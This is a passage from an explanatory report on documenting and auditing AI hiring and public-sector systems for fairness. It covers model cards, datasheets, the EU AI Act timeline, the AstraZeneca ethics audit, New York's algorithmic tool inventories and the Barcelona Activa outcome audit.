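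Neither duty applies yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, moved back 16 months to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and began on 2 August 2026.

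The amendment changed the timetable more than the content. According to Mills, the obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight are unchanged, though *EU AI Act implementation*, a summary by the ALFIE research project, reports simpler obligations for smaller organisations. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. The delay could matter a good deal for a particular product, because the Act as adopted in 2024 exempted most systems already on the market unless their design later changed significantly. If that exemption still holds, a vendor that starts selling the retailer's flag in the EU in March 2027 may never have to write the technical documentation.

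### One decision in two documents

Suppose the retailer's data team writes a datasheet for the 2,000 past hires and the vendor writes a model card for the program, both honest and thorough. The decision to flag everyone who scores 60 or more, whatever their age, would appear in these documents roughly as follows.

| Part of the decision | Datasheet for the past hires | Model card for the program |
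|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 1,000 were under 25 when they applied and 1,000 were older. All of them got a job, so the data contain no rejected applicants. | Tested on 2,000 past hires of one retailer. |
| Target | "Left early" means that payroll recorded a departure within six months. Shift patterns may explain some departures. | Predicts departure within six months. |
| Threshold | No entry. | Tested at a score of 60 for all ages. |
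| Results by age | No entry, because the data existed before the program scored anyone. | Precision is 70% in both groups. The false positive rate is 30% for younger people and 7.5% for older people. |
| Consequence of a flag | May warn against using the data to reject applicants. | Intended for use by recruiters. The employer decides what to do with a flag. |
| Alternatives, objections and the person responsible | No entry. | No entry. |

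A union official with both documents could see the gap in false positive rates and, because the datasheet mentions the shifts, could question whether it is fair to predict early leaving. But neither document would show that managers had considered phoning flagged applicants, or why they decided against it. The vendor could not have included this, because it sells to many employers and may not know that this one does not interview flagged applicants.

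The AI Act's technical documentation comes closer because it has to cover design choices, but the vendor writes that too, so it would explain the vendor's choices rather than the retailer's. The rejected phone calls would fit best in a document that the deployer writes about the people it affects. The fundamental rights impact assessment is such a document, but the retailer falls outside its scope.

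### How much people write about fairness

The largest count of real documents comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. About 43 per cent had documentation in the form of a model card, and these models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. A program searched the 32,111 cards for the standard sections. It found a training section in 74.3 per cent of them, but a limitations section in only 17.4 per cent and an evaluation section in 15.4 per cent. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the shares were higher, at 39 per cent for limitations and 47 per cent for evaluation.

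Even a card with an evaluation section may not help readers assess fairness. Liang and colleagues found that developers tended to report one result for the whole test dataset, which can hide errors concentrated in one group. For example, the retailer's flag has an overall false positive rate of about 16 per cent, which does not show the gap between younger and older people.

Bhat and colleagues studied fewer documents but read them by hand. They checked 102 model cards from Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and company websites, plus 30 descriptions of models whose developers didn't claim to follow the model card format, against 22 yes-or-no questions. Only 35 per cent discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10 per cent described how the developer had dealt with an ethical problem or gave any measurement of one. These figures are generous, because a vague sentence was enough for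 a "yes". On bias, one company's card stated only that the company had tried to avoid it by leaving demographic data out of the model. The same statement about the retailer's program would also earn a "yes", because the program never receives an applicant's sex, even though it marks down gaps in employment.

More recent cards seem to cover technical matters more fully. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Roughly 60 per cent mentioned unsuitable uses, and only about 20 per cent dealt with interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why the model produces its outputs. The sample is small and its categories differ from those used in 2022, so it is risky to infer a trend from the comparison. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared ten cards with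 published ethics guidelines, but five of the cards were ones that earlier researchers had praised, which makes the sample much more useful for learning what a good card contains than for estimating how common good cards are.

Encouragement alone has done little to fill the gap. Hugging Face labels the description of every model a "model card" and offers training in how to write one, yet Bhat and colleagues found that its cards contained about as much information as GitHub descriptions with no such label. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards in their sample discussed ethics or bias. A plausible reason, given in *Can AI be Auditable?*, is that developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as slow and optional. A law can make documentation compulsory, which will surely raise the share of completed forms, but a higher share would not show whether filling them in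 changes how developers think.

### Whether people notice more

Boyd tested how a datasheet affects its reader. The 23 participants worked with machine learning or were studying it, and all received the same assignment, in which a chain of jewellery shops wanted a program to detect faces on its security cameras and, later, to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd supplied 171 photographs as a sample of the training data, chosen so that 71 per cent appeared to show men and 89 per cent white people. A program trained on such pictures may well make more mistakes with women and people who are not white. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also got a datasheet. All 23 then spent about 25 minutes exploring the material and thinking aloud, without knowing that the study was about ethics.

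Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before anyone asked, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the datasheet had made no difference, random assignment would still have produced a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time.

In the interviews afterwards, all 12 participants without a datasheet eventually named an ethical problem, although five did so only when Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal issues. They evidently knew enough to recognise the problem but had not thought it part of the task. The only person who never mentioned one had a datasheet and did not open it. Boyd concludes that simply asking engineers about ethics might help a great deal, but suspects that they would soon say "no" out of habit if asked at every meeting, and so suggests asking at irregular intervals.

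Boyd's datasheet was also probably better than many real ones. It stated that the photographs came from a source whose users were mostly white and male. An engineer in a hurry might have left this out, and readers would then have had to spot the imbalance in the pictures. The timing may also have helped. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about race and policing.

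More importantly for the deliberation argument, Boyd's participants read a datasheet but did not write one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the hope that writing a datasheet will help its author anticipate ethical issues, which is close to what Mökander and colleagues expect of audit records. Boyd's result supports the different claim that a document can alert the next person who uses the data to such issues.

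Bhat and colleagues came closer to testing the effect on the writer. They built DocML, a tool that sits beside the code while a data scientist works and displays the sections of a model card with short explanations and examples. It also warns the author about empty sections before export. They gave 16 people an incomplete model card and asked them to choose a model, build another and update the card, with about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. Eight had the tool. All 16 had already heard of model cards, so any difference between the groups came from the tool and not from learning that the format existed.

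Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity, and none of the eight without it did. If three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, there was a one in ten chance that all three would be in the DocML group. One of the three also had a technical fault and got the tool only at the end of the second task, so DocML may have influenced just two people. The tool did not make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three inconsistencies between each card and the code, 24 in each group, and participants corrected nine with the tool and ten without it.

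### Whether people decide differently

An engineer who notices a problem may still ignore it or choose a poor fix. In Boyd's study, two participants considered darkening the faces in existing photographs to correct the racial imbalance. One of them had a datasheet and dropped the idea after realising that faces differ in more than skin tone. The other, who had no datasheet, started looking for a way to automate it.

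Four participants proposed replacing the entire dataset, and all four had a datasheet. This is the best sign in any of these studies that a document might change a decision. Boyd is cautious about it because the participants made few comparable decisions, and ranking those decisions would require judging which were better. The participants also didn't have to defend their proposals to a manager with a deadline. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the whole project, which would have protected shoppers more thoroughly than replacing the photographs.

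Liang and colleagues tested whether detailed model cards change how often people download a model. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and used 92 similar models without new cards as a control group. Downloads rose by 29 per cent in one batch of 16 models (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5 per cent). They rose by 2.2 per cent in the other batch, which had 26 models, almost the same as the 2.4 per cent in the control group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the larger batch.

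Even the larger figure would be weak evidence about fairness. A good model card should attract some users and put others off, because they learn from it that the model is unsuitable for their purpose. If the retailer's vendor published the two false positive rates and sales went up, employers might be choosing the program because the vendor was candid, without looking at the rates.

In 14 interviews and 27 workshops, Madaio and colleagues asked practitioners what a checklist might change. People said fairness work happened when a committed individual pushed for it. These individuals worried about their careers, and one complained of having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel" because no point in the process called for anyone to speak up. A checklist could help less by prompting reflection than by making it an ordinary part of the job to raise a concern. This fits the retailer's case fairly well.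 Its head of recruitment already agreed with the union that phoning flagged applicants was worth the cost, so a rule that management must answer such an objection before launch might have helped where more reflection would not.

Some of the same practitioners feared that colleagues would tick the items and consider the system fair, as had happened with software security checklists. Others expected teams to game any numerical target, so the final checklist contains no thresholds and instead has teams "scrutinize" their plans. Problems with checklists in other fields support these concerns. Madaio and colleagues recount that airline pilots missed critical actions because they skipped items they considered redundant or ran several together. Some surgeons at first refused to use checklists at all. Researchers attributed the aviation failures largely to airlines' procedures and culture, and to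 manufacturers' checklists that airlines had seldom adapted to their own way of working.

A general-purpose fairness checklist has the same weakness. In a follow-up paper, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues examined how practitioners adapt such a checklist to their own products. An item about "stakeholder groups" becomes useful to the retailer only when somebody replaces the phrase with specific groups, such as applicants under 25 or women with gaps in employment.

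Madaio and colleagues collected people's hopes and fears but did not measure what teams did with the finished checklist. Boyd, Bhat, Liang and their colleagues did not follow a working team from writing a document to changing a system either. These studies give reason to believe that a well-written document or a timely prompt makes some people notice more. So far, only argument supports the claim that writing such a document leads an organisation to treat people more fairly.

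### When a language model drafts the document

The argument depends on a person writing the documents. Companies have good reasons to use a language model instead, because few people understand both the law and the software, and those who do are expensive. Sovrano and colleagues investigated how far AI tools could reduce the cost of documenting systems under the AI Act. They turned the Act's requirements into a list of questions and prepared draft documentation for two open-source systems, one that assesses credit and one that estimates medical expenses. They then used two kinds of tool to look for gaps in the drafts, and three independent legal experts judged the same drafts for comparison.

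The first tool was ChatGPT on its own, in versions 3.5 and 4. It received the documentation in pieces, scored each piece from 1 to 5 on every question, and kept the highest score. The second, DoXpert, first retrieved the passages most relevant to each question and used ChatGPT only to paraphrase them. ChatGPT alone performed poorly, especially on longer documents, while DoXpert's scores correlated moderately with the experts' judgments. The accuracy figures are out of date because these language models are from 2023 and far behind current ones. The design of the test is still relevant, because a more capable model does not remove the difficulty the test exposes.

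Both tools check whether the text contains an answer. Suppose the retailer's documentation says, "We considered a lower threshold for older applicants and rejected it." A tool of this kind would give that sentence a good score whether the managers had argued about the idea for an afternoon or had never heard of it. If the sentence were missing, the tool would report a gap, and the retailer could respond by holding the discussion or by asking a language model to write the sentence. The second option is much quicker, since a model could take the test results and produce a full list of alternatives and reasons within a minute. It could also invent a thoughtful objection from a union representative whom nobody had consulted.

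Something similar happened on a small scale before language models could write convincing reasons. Liang and colleagues found that only 639 of the 32,111 Hugging Face cards had a section on environmental impact, and that 542 of these sections matched text inserted by two automated model-building tools. The number of completed sections was growing, but developers had not written most of them. Liang and colleagues welcome the practice, which is reasonable for carbon emissions because a program can measure them more reliably than a person who has to remember to do it. Error rates by age are also measurements, so the retailer loses nothing if software copies them from the test into the record. A reason for accepting those error rates is different, because it is supposed to report what somebody thought.

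Having a model draft the datasheet does less damage to the benefit that Boyd found, because the datasheet may have helped Boyd's participants even though they had no part in writing it. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) explored how models could fill in dataset documentation, including entries on bias and on how well the data represent people. If a model writes an accurate datasheet for a dataset that would otherwise have none, the next engineer is better off. The risk is that the model confidently invents a claim, such as that the data represent all age groups well, which would reassure an engineer who should be worried about the data.

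A document drafted by a model may therefore still be useful to its readers, but managers may skip the thinking that writing it was supposed to require. An organisation that wants both could reverse the usual order by having managers first write a rough account of the options they considered and why they rejected them. The model would then ask about options they had missed, check their figures against the test results and tidy the prose. At the retailer, it might have asked whether anyone had checked the estimate of two extra staff, which would have required someone to find out.

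An experiment could test whether this works better than an ordinary draft. One group of teams could write the record themselves, a second could edit a model's draft and a third could write nothing, all with the same program and test results. The researchers would compare the thresholds the teams chose and what they did with flagged applicants. They could also take the documents away and ask each team to explain which alternatives it had rejected. Teams that had considered alternatives should find this easy.

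## Auditing the process: scope, evidence and the AstraZeneca case

Even if the retailer's managers wrote their decision record themselves and intended to follow it, the program could still be using a different threshold. A process audit should catch this if the auditor checks the software against the recorded decision. Detailed public accounts of such audits are rare. One of the fullest describes an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca in late 2021, in which the auditors did not examine the software.

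### From a list of systems to a follow-up visit

Suppose the retailer brings in an auditor in September 2027, six months after it switched on the flag for likely early leavers. The auditor first needs a list of every system in scope. The IT department will name the flag and the scoring program, but a regional manager may also have bought a chatbot that screens applicants. The auditor can find such purchases by comparing the department's list with invoices, software logins and what recruiters say they use.

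Nobody can examine every system closely, so the auditor ranks them by risk. A program that predicts how many carrier bags a store will need ranks low. The flag ranks high because it keeps people from getting interviews.

Before looking at any evidence, the auditor and the retailer have to turn the promise of fair AI into checkable criteria. For the flag, they might agree on the following:

| Criterion | Where the auditor looks | What would reveal a failure |
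|---|---|---|
| The list includes every program that scores or ranks applicants. | Invoices, logins, interviews with recruiters | Recruiters use a program that is not on the list. |
| Managers approved the decision record before launch. | The file's version history, minutes | The first version of the file is newer than the launch. |
| The software applies the recorded rule. | Exported settings, change log, version number | The threshold is not 60, or nobody tested the version in use. |
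| One in ten flagged applicants gets an interview, chosen at random. | The log of flags, the interview calendar | There are too few interviews, or only understaffed stores hold them. |
| Managers can explain the alternatives they rejected. | Separate interviews with those who signed | They have no explanation, or their accounts conflict. |

The retailer also has to choose an auditor and agree on access. An internal auditor knows whom to ask but has more reason than an outsider to overlook a colleague's mistake. Unless the contract with the vendor lets the retailer export the settings and read the change log, neither auditor can establish whether the software applies the recorded rule.

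A larger company will have more projects than an auditor can study, so the auditor takes a sample. If 5 of 50 projects have no decision record, an auditor who picks 5 projects at random has a 58 per cent chance of missing all the faulty ones. With a sample of 20, the chance falls to 7 per cent. These odds hold only if the auditor chooses the projects, because a manager who proposes them will tend to propose those with good paperwork, perhaps without meaning to.

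The auditor then interviews the people who signed the record, those who operate the system and some of those it affects. The retailer's record includes a union representative's objection, so the auditor should phone the representative to confirm it.

The auditor next traces one recorded fairness decision to the settings now applied to applicants. Suppose the exported threshold is 60 for all ages, as the managers decided, but the vendor retrained the program in June, according to the change log. A score of 60 may now pick out different people, and the recorded error rates are for the old version. The record doesn't list an update as a reason to reopen the decision, so the auditor would recommend adding it. The auditor also checks the random interviews. If the program flagged 400 applicants in September, about 40 should have had an interview. If the calendar lists only 12, the shortfall is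 very unlikely to be due to chance, and the auditor would ask the stores what happened.

The report lists each criterion, the evidence and the result, along with who has to fix what by when. It should also list what the auditor did not examine. At the follow-up visit, the auditor inspects the settings and the calendar again instead of accepting a letter saying the problem is solved. One auditor interviewed for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) could not repeat several audits because the clients had stopped using the systems.

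### What the frameworks make the auditor produce

Organisations can use an existing procedure such as SMACTR, a widely cited framework for internal audits that Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google, and they designed it for a company's own staff to use before a product launch. The name stands for its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

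During scoping, the auditors write an ethical review of the planned use and an assessment of its social impact. The product team supplies its principles and the product's requirements. During mapping, the auditors record who is responsible for what, interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each failure. Raji and colleagues imagine a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Through the analysis, the auditors find that the booth could exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The auditors then collect documents such as model cards and datasheets, test the system, and finish by writing a summary report and a plan to reduce the risks.

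When documents are missing, auditors may be able to have the product team write them afterwards, or may write them themselves. A late model card is still useful because someone can measure the model's error rates at any time, but a late decision record cannot show that managers deliberated before the launch. Auditors should therefore report the original record as missing, even if the replacement is excellent.

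SMACTR also starts after the organisation has chosen which system to audit. Raji and colleagues call that choice equally important but leave it to others. A company could follow all five stages for one product and never discover a regional manager's chatbot.

Other auditing frameworks produce different documents. Floridi, Holweg and colleagues designed capAI in 2022 around the draft EU AI Act. Z-Inspection, which Zicari and colleagues described in 2021, has experts from several disciplines work through scenarios of how people will use a system. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI in general.

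| Framework | Main products | What they would contain about the flag |
|---|---|---|
| SMACTR | Impact assessment, test results, plan for reducing risks, summary report | The gap in false positive rates and what the team proposes to do about it |
| capAI | Internal review protocol, summary datasheet, optional public scorecard | Test results and reasons in the protocol, far less in the scorecard |
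| Z-Inspection | Report on ethical tensions, with recommendations | The conflict between the stores' interests and those of young applicants who would have stayed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | List of departures from the standard and, if the organisation passes, a certificate | Whether the retailer has a working procedure for assessing such tools, and possibly nothing about this one |

The certificate would tell the union least about the flag, although it is the easiest of these products to put on a website.

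Auditors follow the frameworks loosely. Schiff and colleagues found that SMACTR's sequence of stages described real audits well, but auditors adapted the documents to each client and did not produce a consistent set. Two companies can therefore both report an "AI ethics audit" even if one company's auditor tested a model and the other's only read documentation.

### AstraZeneca, 2020 to 2021

AstraZeneca, headquartered in Cambridge, England, had more than 76,000 employees at the time of the audit. It uses AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published five principles: AI at the company should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. On fairness, it promised to try to use robust, inclusive datasets, and to treat people equitably in the design,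 process and "outcome distribution" of its systems.

The company took over six months to formulate these principles and another year to introduce them across the business. A compliance document broke each principle into more specific commitments, and an online "playbook" gave staff guidance on how to build and test systems. The company also created a board to review high-risk uses and an internal advisory service. About four full-time employees coordinated this work during 2020 and 2021.

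Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent the audit. They attended weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some more than once. The interviews lasted one to two hours, and they took notes instead of recording. They found new interviewees through earlier ones, which is a practical way to reach the people involved but may miss people nobody recommended.

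The audit took place in the last quarter of 2021. AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it, and an outside firm carried it out. The auditors reviewed the company's structures and procedures for governing AI, then examined selected projects in depth. They interviewed decision-makers and reviewed samples of documentation. The work took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. Mökander and Floridi call it "relatively light-touch" because the auditors did not review source code or datasets in detail, or test any model's outputs.

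Some employees found the focus on process odd. "We are only talking about basic assumptions and the completeness of our documentation," one told the researchers, wondering what this had to do with AI. Mökander and Floridi reply that a process audit needs less access to confidential material and can improve systems that the company has not built yet. These are real advantages, but AstraZeneca had promised fair outcomes as well as a fair process, and interviews about procedures could not establish whether the outcomes were fair.

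Aerospace auditors follow a stricter rule, according to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of audits that look beyond the AI model itself. They must gather evidence at the same level as the requirement, so a requirement about the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. By that rule, AstraZeneca's auditors would have needed data on how patients or employees fared. Mökander and colleagues had themselves argued in 2021 that ethics-based audits of systems that change over time need at least some continuous monitoring of the systems' effects.

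The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave business areas a reason to develop procedures they could show the auditors. Several interviewees worried that preparing for the audit was becoming an end in itself. One employee credited the company's AI ethics team, rather than the auditors, with "new points to consider when developing an AI solution". This is some support for the claim that such work makes people deliberate, but the study does not describe any design that changed as a result or give the auditors' conclusions about individual projects.

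Mökander and Floridi set out to observe and describe the difficulties of carrying out an audit, and the study is valuable for that purpose. They did not try to measure the audit's effects on AI systems. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. Mökander discloses in his thesis that the funding and the access to the company came from the same agreement, and he thanks an employee of its research data office as a co-author of part of the thesis. The two researchers told participants that their work would be critical, and they did publish findings unfavourable to the company, but readers still have no independent way to learn what the researchers didn't get to see.

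AstraZeneca's experience from 2021 still matters because newer research contains few comparable cases. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 relevant ones. Nearly two-thirds of these proposed or discussed an audit method rather than applying an existing one.

### Systems missing from the list

AstraZeneca's auditors ran into trouble at the first step because the company could not agree on what counted as AI. Internal audit staff feared that a narrow definition would let risky systems escape attention, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would burden well-established methods with new rules. One manager insisted that the team did only "large scale analytics" and had no AI projects.

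The company settled on using examples to define the scope. A statistical test that a researcher runs during data analysis was out of scope, but an automated test that helps assign patients to the arms of a clinical trial was included. This distinction is sensible because what a system does to people matters more than the technique behind it. At the retailer, a spreadsheet formula that rejects applicants would be in scope even if nobody would call it AI.

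AstraZeneca had no inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify and select the projects they would examine. Schiff and colleagues heard similar accounts from other firms, which often lacked a list of their models or could not say which data had gone into which model. An auditor can detect the problem by asking IT, purchasing and the staff who use the software for separate lists. If the lists differ, the auditor should report this before choosing a sample.

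New York City agencies report their algorithmic tools every year under Local Law 35, which is separate from the city's bias audit law, but nobody verifies the resulting list. A tool belongs on the list if it uses machine learning or similar analysis, helps to make decisions, and materially affects the public. According to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), 58 agencies took part for 2025, of which 19 reported a total of 86 tools and 39 reported none. The total was 55 a year earlier, but the list doesn't show how much of the increase came from new tools and how much from better reporting.

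The office that compiles the list cannot check all of it. Agencies certify their own submissions, according to a city council hearing recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024), also from citymeetings.nyc, records an official at the same hearing saying that agencies had achieved "100% compliance" in all four years. This may mean only that every agency returned its form. The exchange also concerned the number of tools identified, which reports before 2023 gave alongside the number reported but later ones omit. Without it, outsiders cannot see how many tools agencies considered and left out.

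The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, has audited the city's arrangements twice. In 2023 he found them "ad hoc and incomplete" (City & State, 2023). In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, he found that the city had only partly carried out each of his three earlier recommendations and had not finished rules for approving tools or for monitoring their accuracy and bias (Smart Cities Dive). Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) adds that the city still had no complete inventory, relied on agencies to report their own tools, and carried out some risk assessments only voluntarily. A city spokesperson replied that the latest list contained a record number of tools, which is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a longer list can still be incomplete.

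The Department of Buildings is a good place to look for unreported AI tools. In 2023, The Forum reported that the department let facade inspectors use AI to find defects but did not require them to tell the department when they did. The department reports no tools in the 2025 list. This may be correct, since inspectors may not use AI or their tools may fail the three-part test. An auditor could find out by asking a sample of inspectors what software they used on their last few buildings. Agencies that report nothing generally deserve at least as many spot checks as agencies that report a lot.

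An auditor also can't conclude much from a tool's presence on the list. The city's child welfare agency lists a program that predicts which children under investigation are most likely to suffer severe harm. Staff have time for an extra quality review of about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year, and the program helps them choose which ones. The entry describes the program's purpose and training data but doesn't include error rates for different groups of families. According to the entry, neither reviewers nor investigators see the scores. An auditor could check that claim by looking at who has permission to open them, but would have to request or calculate the error rates.

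New York State has problems similar to the city's. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that DiNapoli's 2025 audit found that state agencies used AI in areas from prison surveillance to elder care without an inventory, and largely had to interpret their responsibilities themselves.

### Business units and suppliers

Even with a complete list, AstraZeneca's divisions could have disagreed about which systems were high-risk. Its business areas are independent, and the company let each develop its own way of governing AI as long as it respected the five principles. In research and development, where many employees work with patients or their data, people mostly thought of risk as harm to patients, while people in the commercial division thought of financial and contractual risk. Both kinds of risk are real, but a rule that high-risk systems need more scrutiny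 has little effect if two divisions can rate the same system differently.

The auditor can reveal such differences by asking each division to rate the risk of the same imaginary system from a written description. At the retailer, human resources might rate the flag high-risk because it turns people away, while store managers rate it low-risk because it saves them time. Mökander and Floridi recommend checking compliance with fixed rules the same way in every division, and adapting the more open-ended questions about risk to each one.

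During the audit, people in some parts of AstraZeneca still did not know about the compliance document. An auditor who interviews only the people responsible for a policy will rarely discover this. To find out, the auditor needs to talk to a few developers picked at random from the staff directory.

Systems bought from outside suppliers left the most serious gap in the evidence. AstraZeneca's compliance document called for robust, inclusive training data, so the auditors asked how teams had collected and cleaned theirs. For bought-in systems, neither the company nor the auditors could fully see the data or how the supplier had used it. One participant had asked a partner for access and failed to get it: "You will have to ask [the external partner]." In such cases the auditor should mark the criterion as unverified, because readers could take a pass based on the team's reasonable effort to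 mean that somebody had seen the data.

If a company enforces its principles only on systems it builds, a team with a risky project also has an incentive to avoid scrutiny by buying the system from someone else. Mökander and Floridi want companies to add ethical criteria to their existing purchasing procedures. Before signing the contract, while it still has some bargaining power, the retailer would ask for a description of the training data, access to the change log and notice of every update.

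An auditor could detect the incentive by comparing the two groups of systems. If the riskiest tools all come from suppliers and have the least documentation, the auditor should ask why the company bought them. Public lists may not help much with this comparison. New York City agencies had no explicit duty to report contract terms or subcontractors, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024), though the city asked them for more detail about vendors in the 2025 list.

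The supplier may not have the answers either. Many products now contain a general-purpose model from one of a few large developers, and Davis and colleagues point out that firms building on such a model have little control over it. The retailer's vendor could switch to a newer model and change applicants' scores without anyone at the retailer deciding to do so. Most evaluation methods would not address such a change. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which over 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 per cent targeted the full system.

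### Open questions and checklists

AstraZeneca's auditors asked managers and developers to explain how and why they had built a system, and what evidence would show that it was fair, rather than recording "yes" or "no" on a checklist. The auditors and the company's own experts sometimes debated how to measure a model's properties, and Mökander and Floridi considered these debates the most fruitful part of the audit. One auditor said that the richest information came from listening to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions.

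If an auditor asks the retailer's head of recruitment whether managers considered alternatives to rejecting flagged applicants, the answer is "yes", and a checklist would record a pass. If the auditor asks how they considered them, the two will discuss the phone calls, the estimate of two extra staff, and who produced that estimate. The auditor may then learn that nobody did any sums.

The evidence for this preference is weak. It consists of the opinions of two observers and their interviewees about one audit, and no second team audited the same projects with a checklist for comparison. Open questions can also lead two auditors to different conclusions about the same project, because they can follow different leads. A reasonable compromise is to use open questions to find out what happened and fixed criteria to decide whether the project passes. An auditor can spot box-ticking when unrelated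 projects have identically worded records, or when project owners cannot add anything to what they wrote.

### Whom auditors ask and what they count as success

The AstraZeneca case concerns one company, whereas Schiff and colleagues interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and five had internal auditors. Ten offered only governance audits, five offered only algorithm audits, four offered both, and four sold auditing software. The researchers had approached 100 people, so those with more to be proud of may have been more likely to agree. Almost all the work was for private companies, and it predates the final AI Act.

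The auditors spent most of their time with technical and governance staff. They sought out members of the public in only a few cases and seldom involved vulnerable groups. This matters for fairness because people inside the company may not know how the system affects those outside it. The retailer's recruiters, for example, meet only one in ten of the flagged applicants. Readers can detect this weakness in an audit report if everyone on its list of interviewees works for the company or its vendor.

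Schiff and colleagues also asked auditors how they knew whether an audit had succeeded. Many had no specific measure, and some said they had not thought about it before. They mentioned finishing the report, raising awareness or seeing the client adopt their recommendations. Some pointed to changes in a system, and one described removing 20 variables from a client's model and adjusting its settings, which left it with far less disparate impact. Such results are closer to what applicants care about than a finished report is. A client can find out whether an auditor has a measure of success, and whether the audit has anything to do with outcomes, by asking before it starts which figure should be different a year later.

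Many of these auditors spent much of their time helping clients build the documentation and governance that an audit requires. One said that clients were "nowhere near ready" for an audit. This help may have been the most useful thing they could offer, but it blurs the line between auditing and consulting. An auditor who writes the retailer's procedure and later checks it is assessing their own work. This overlap is easy to detect from invoices and the authorship of the documents, but outsiders could not have checked for it because almost all the final reports were for internal readers.

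### What a process audit can certify

A process audit can support specific statements about a particular period. The retailer's auditor could certify that managers approved the decision record before the launch, that the program used the recorded threshold on the day of the inspection, and that the random interviews took place. If the managers gave matching accounts in separate interviews, the auditor could add that they understood the alternatives they had rejected. A union negotiating with the retailer would find these statements useful, because each one rules out an excuse the retailer might otherwise make.

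The auditor cannot certify unlisted systems or training data that others refused to share. Mökander and Floridi accept that a process audit without technical tests also cannot establish what a system does to people over time. The retailer could meet every criterion in the auditor's table without narrowing the gap in false positive rates, because its managers recorded that gap and accepted it.

An honest certificate would therefore list the systems and dates it covers, and state whether the auditor saw the settings or relied on managers' descriptions of them. The retailer's certificate would also need to state that the auditor did not measure how applicants of different ages fared, so that the union could ask for those figures.

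## Measuring outcomes and the ways a passing result can mislead

To give the union those figures, an auditor has to count what happened to applicants of different ages. The arithmetic is simple, but the auditor can pass an unfair system by counting the wrong decision, combining results from different jobs or relying on poor records.

### The steps of an outcome audit

An audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, is a good example because it covered the whole route from vacancy to hire. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. An analyst at the agency turns an employer's requirements into search terms, enters them into a commercial platform called TalentClue and picks a shortlist from the results. The employer then decides whom to hire. Galdón-Clavell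 works at Eticas, the firm that carried out the audit.

The auditor starts by choosing which decision to measure, since most hiring processes contain several. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, suggests asking at each stage where a disparity enters, such as whether the search finds qualified people from each group at similar rates and whether recruiters overrule the system equally often for each. In Barcelona, the result depended heavily on the stage measured. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of the people employers hired, a difference that could easily be chance. But analysts had shortlisted men more often than women, by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017. The reassuring figure for hires is the less reliable one, because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions.

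The auditor then needs records of everyone who entered the process, including the people it rejected, with each person's group, the job, the date and the version of the software. In Barcelona, 24 per cent of records lacked the candidate's gender, and missing demographic data is a serious problem in New York's bias audits too. The records contained nothing on skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare equally qualified men and women. Nobody had recorded which search terms the analysts chose, or whether they used the platform's filters for sex and age. The data also included no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. The auditor could not tell whether the agency had failed to reach them, searches had excluded them, or somebody had cut them from the dataset. A firm may also show an auditor better behaviour than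 it shows the public. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions the related danger that someone may pick the data or model that gives the most favourable figures.

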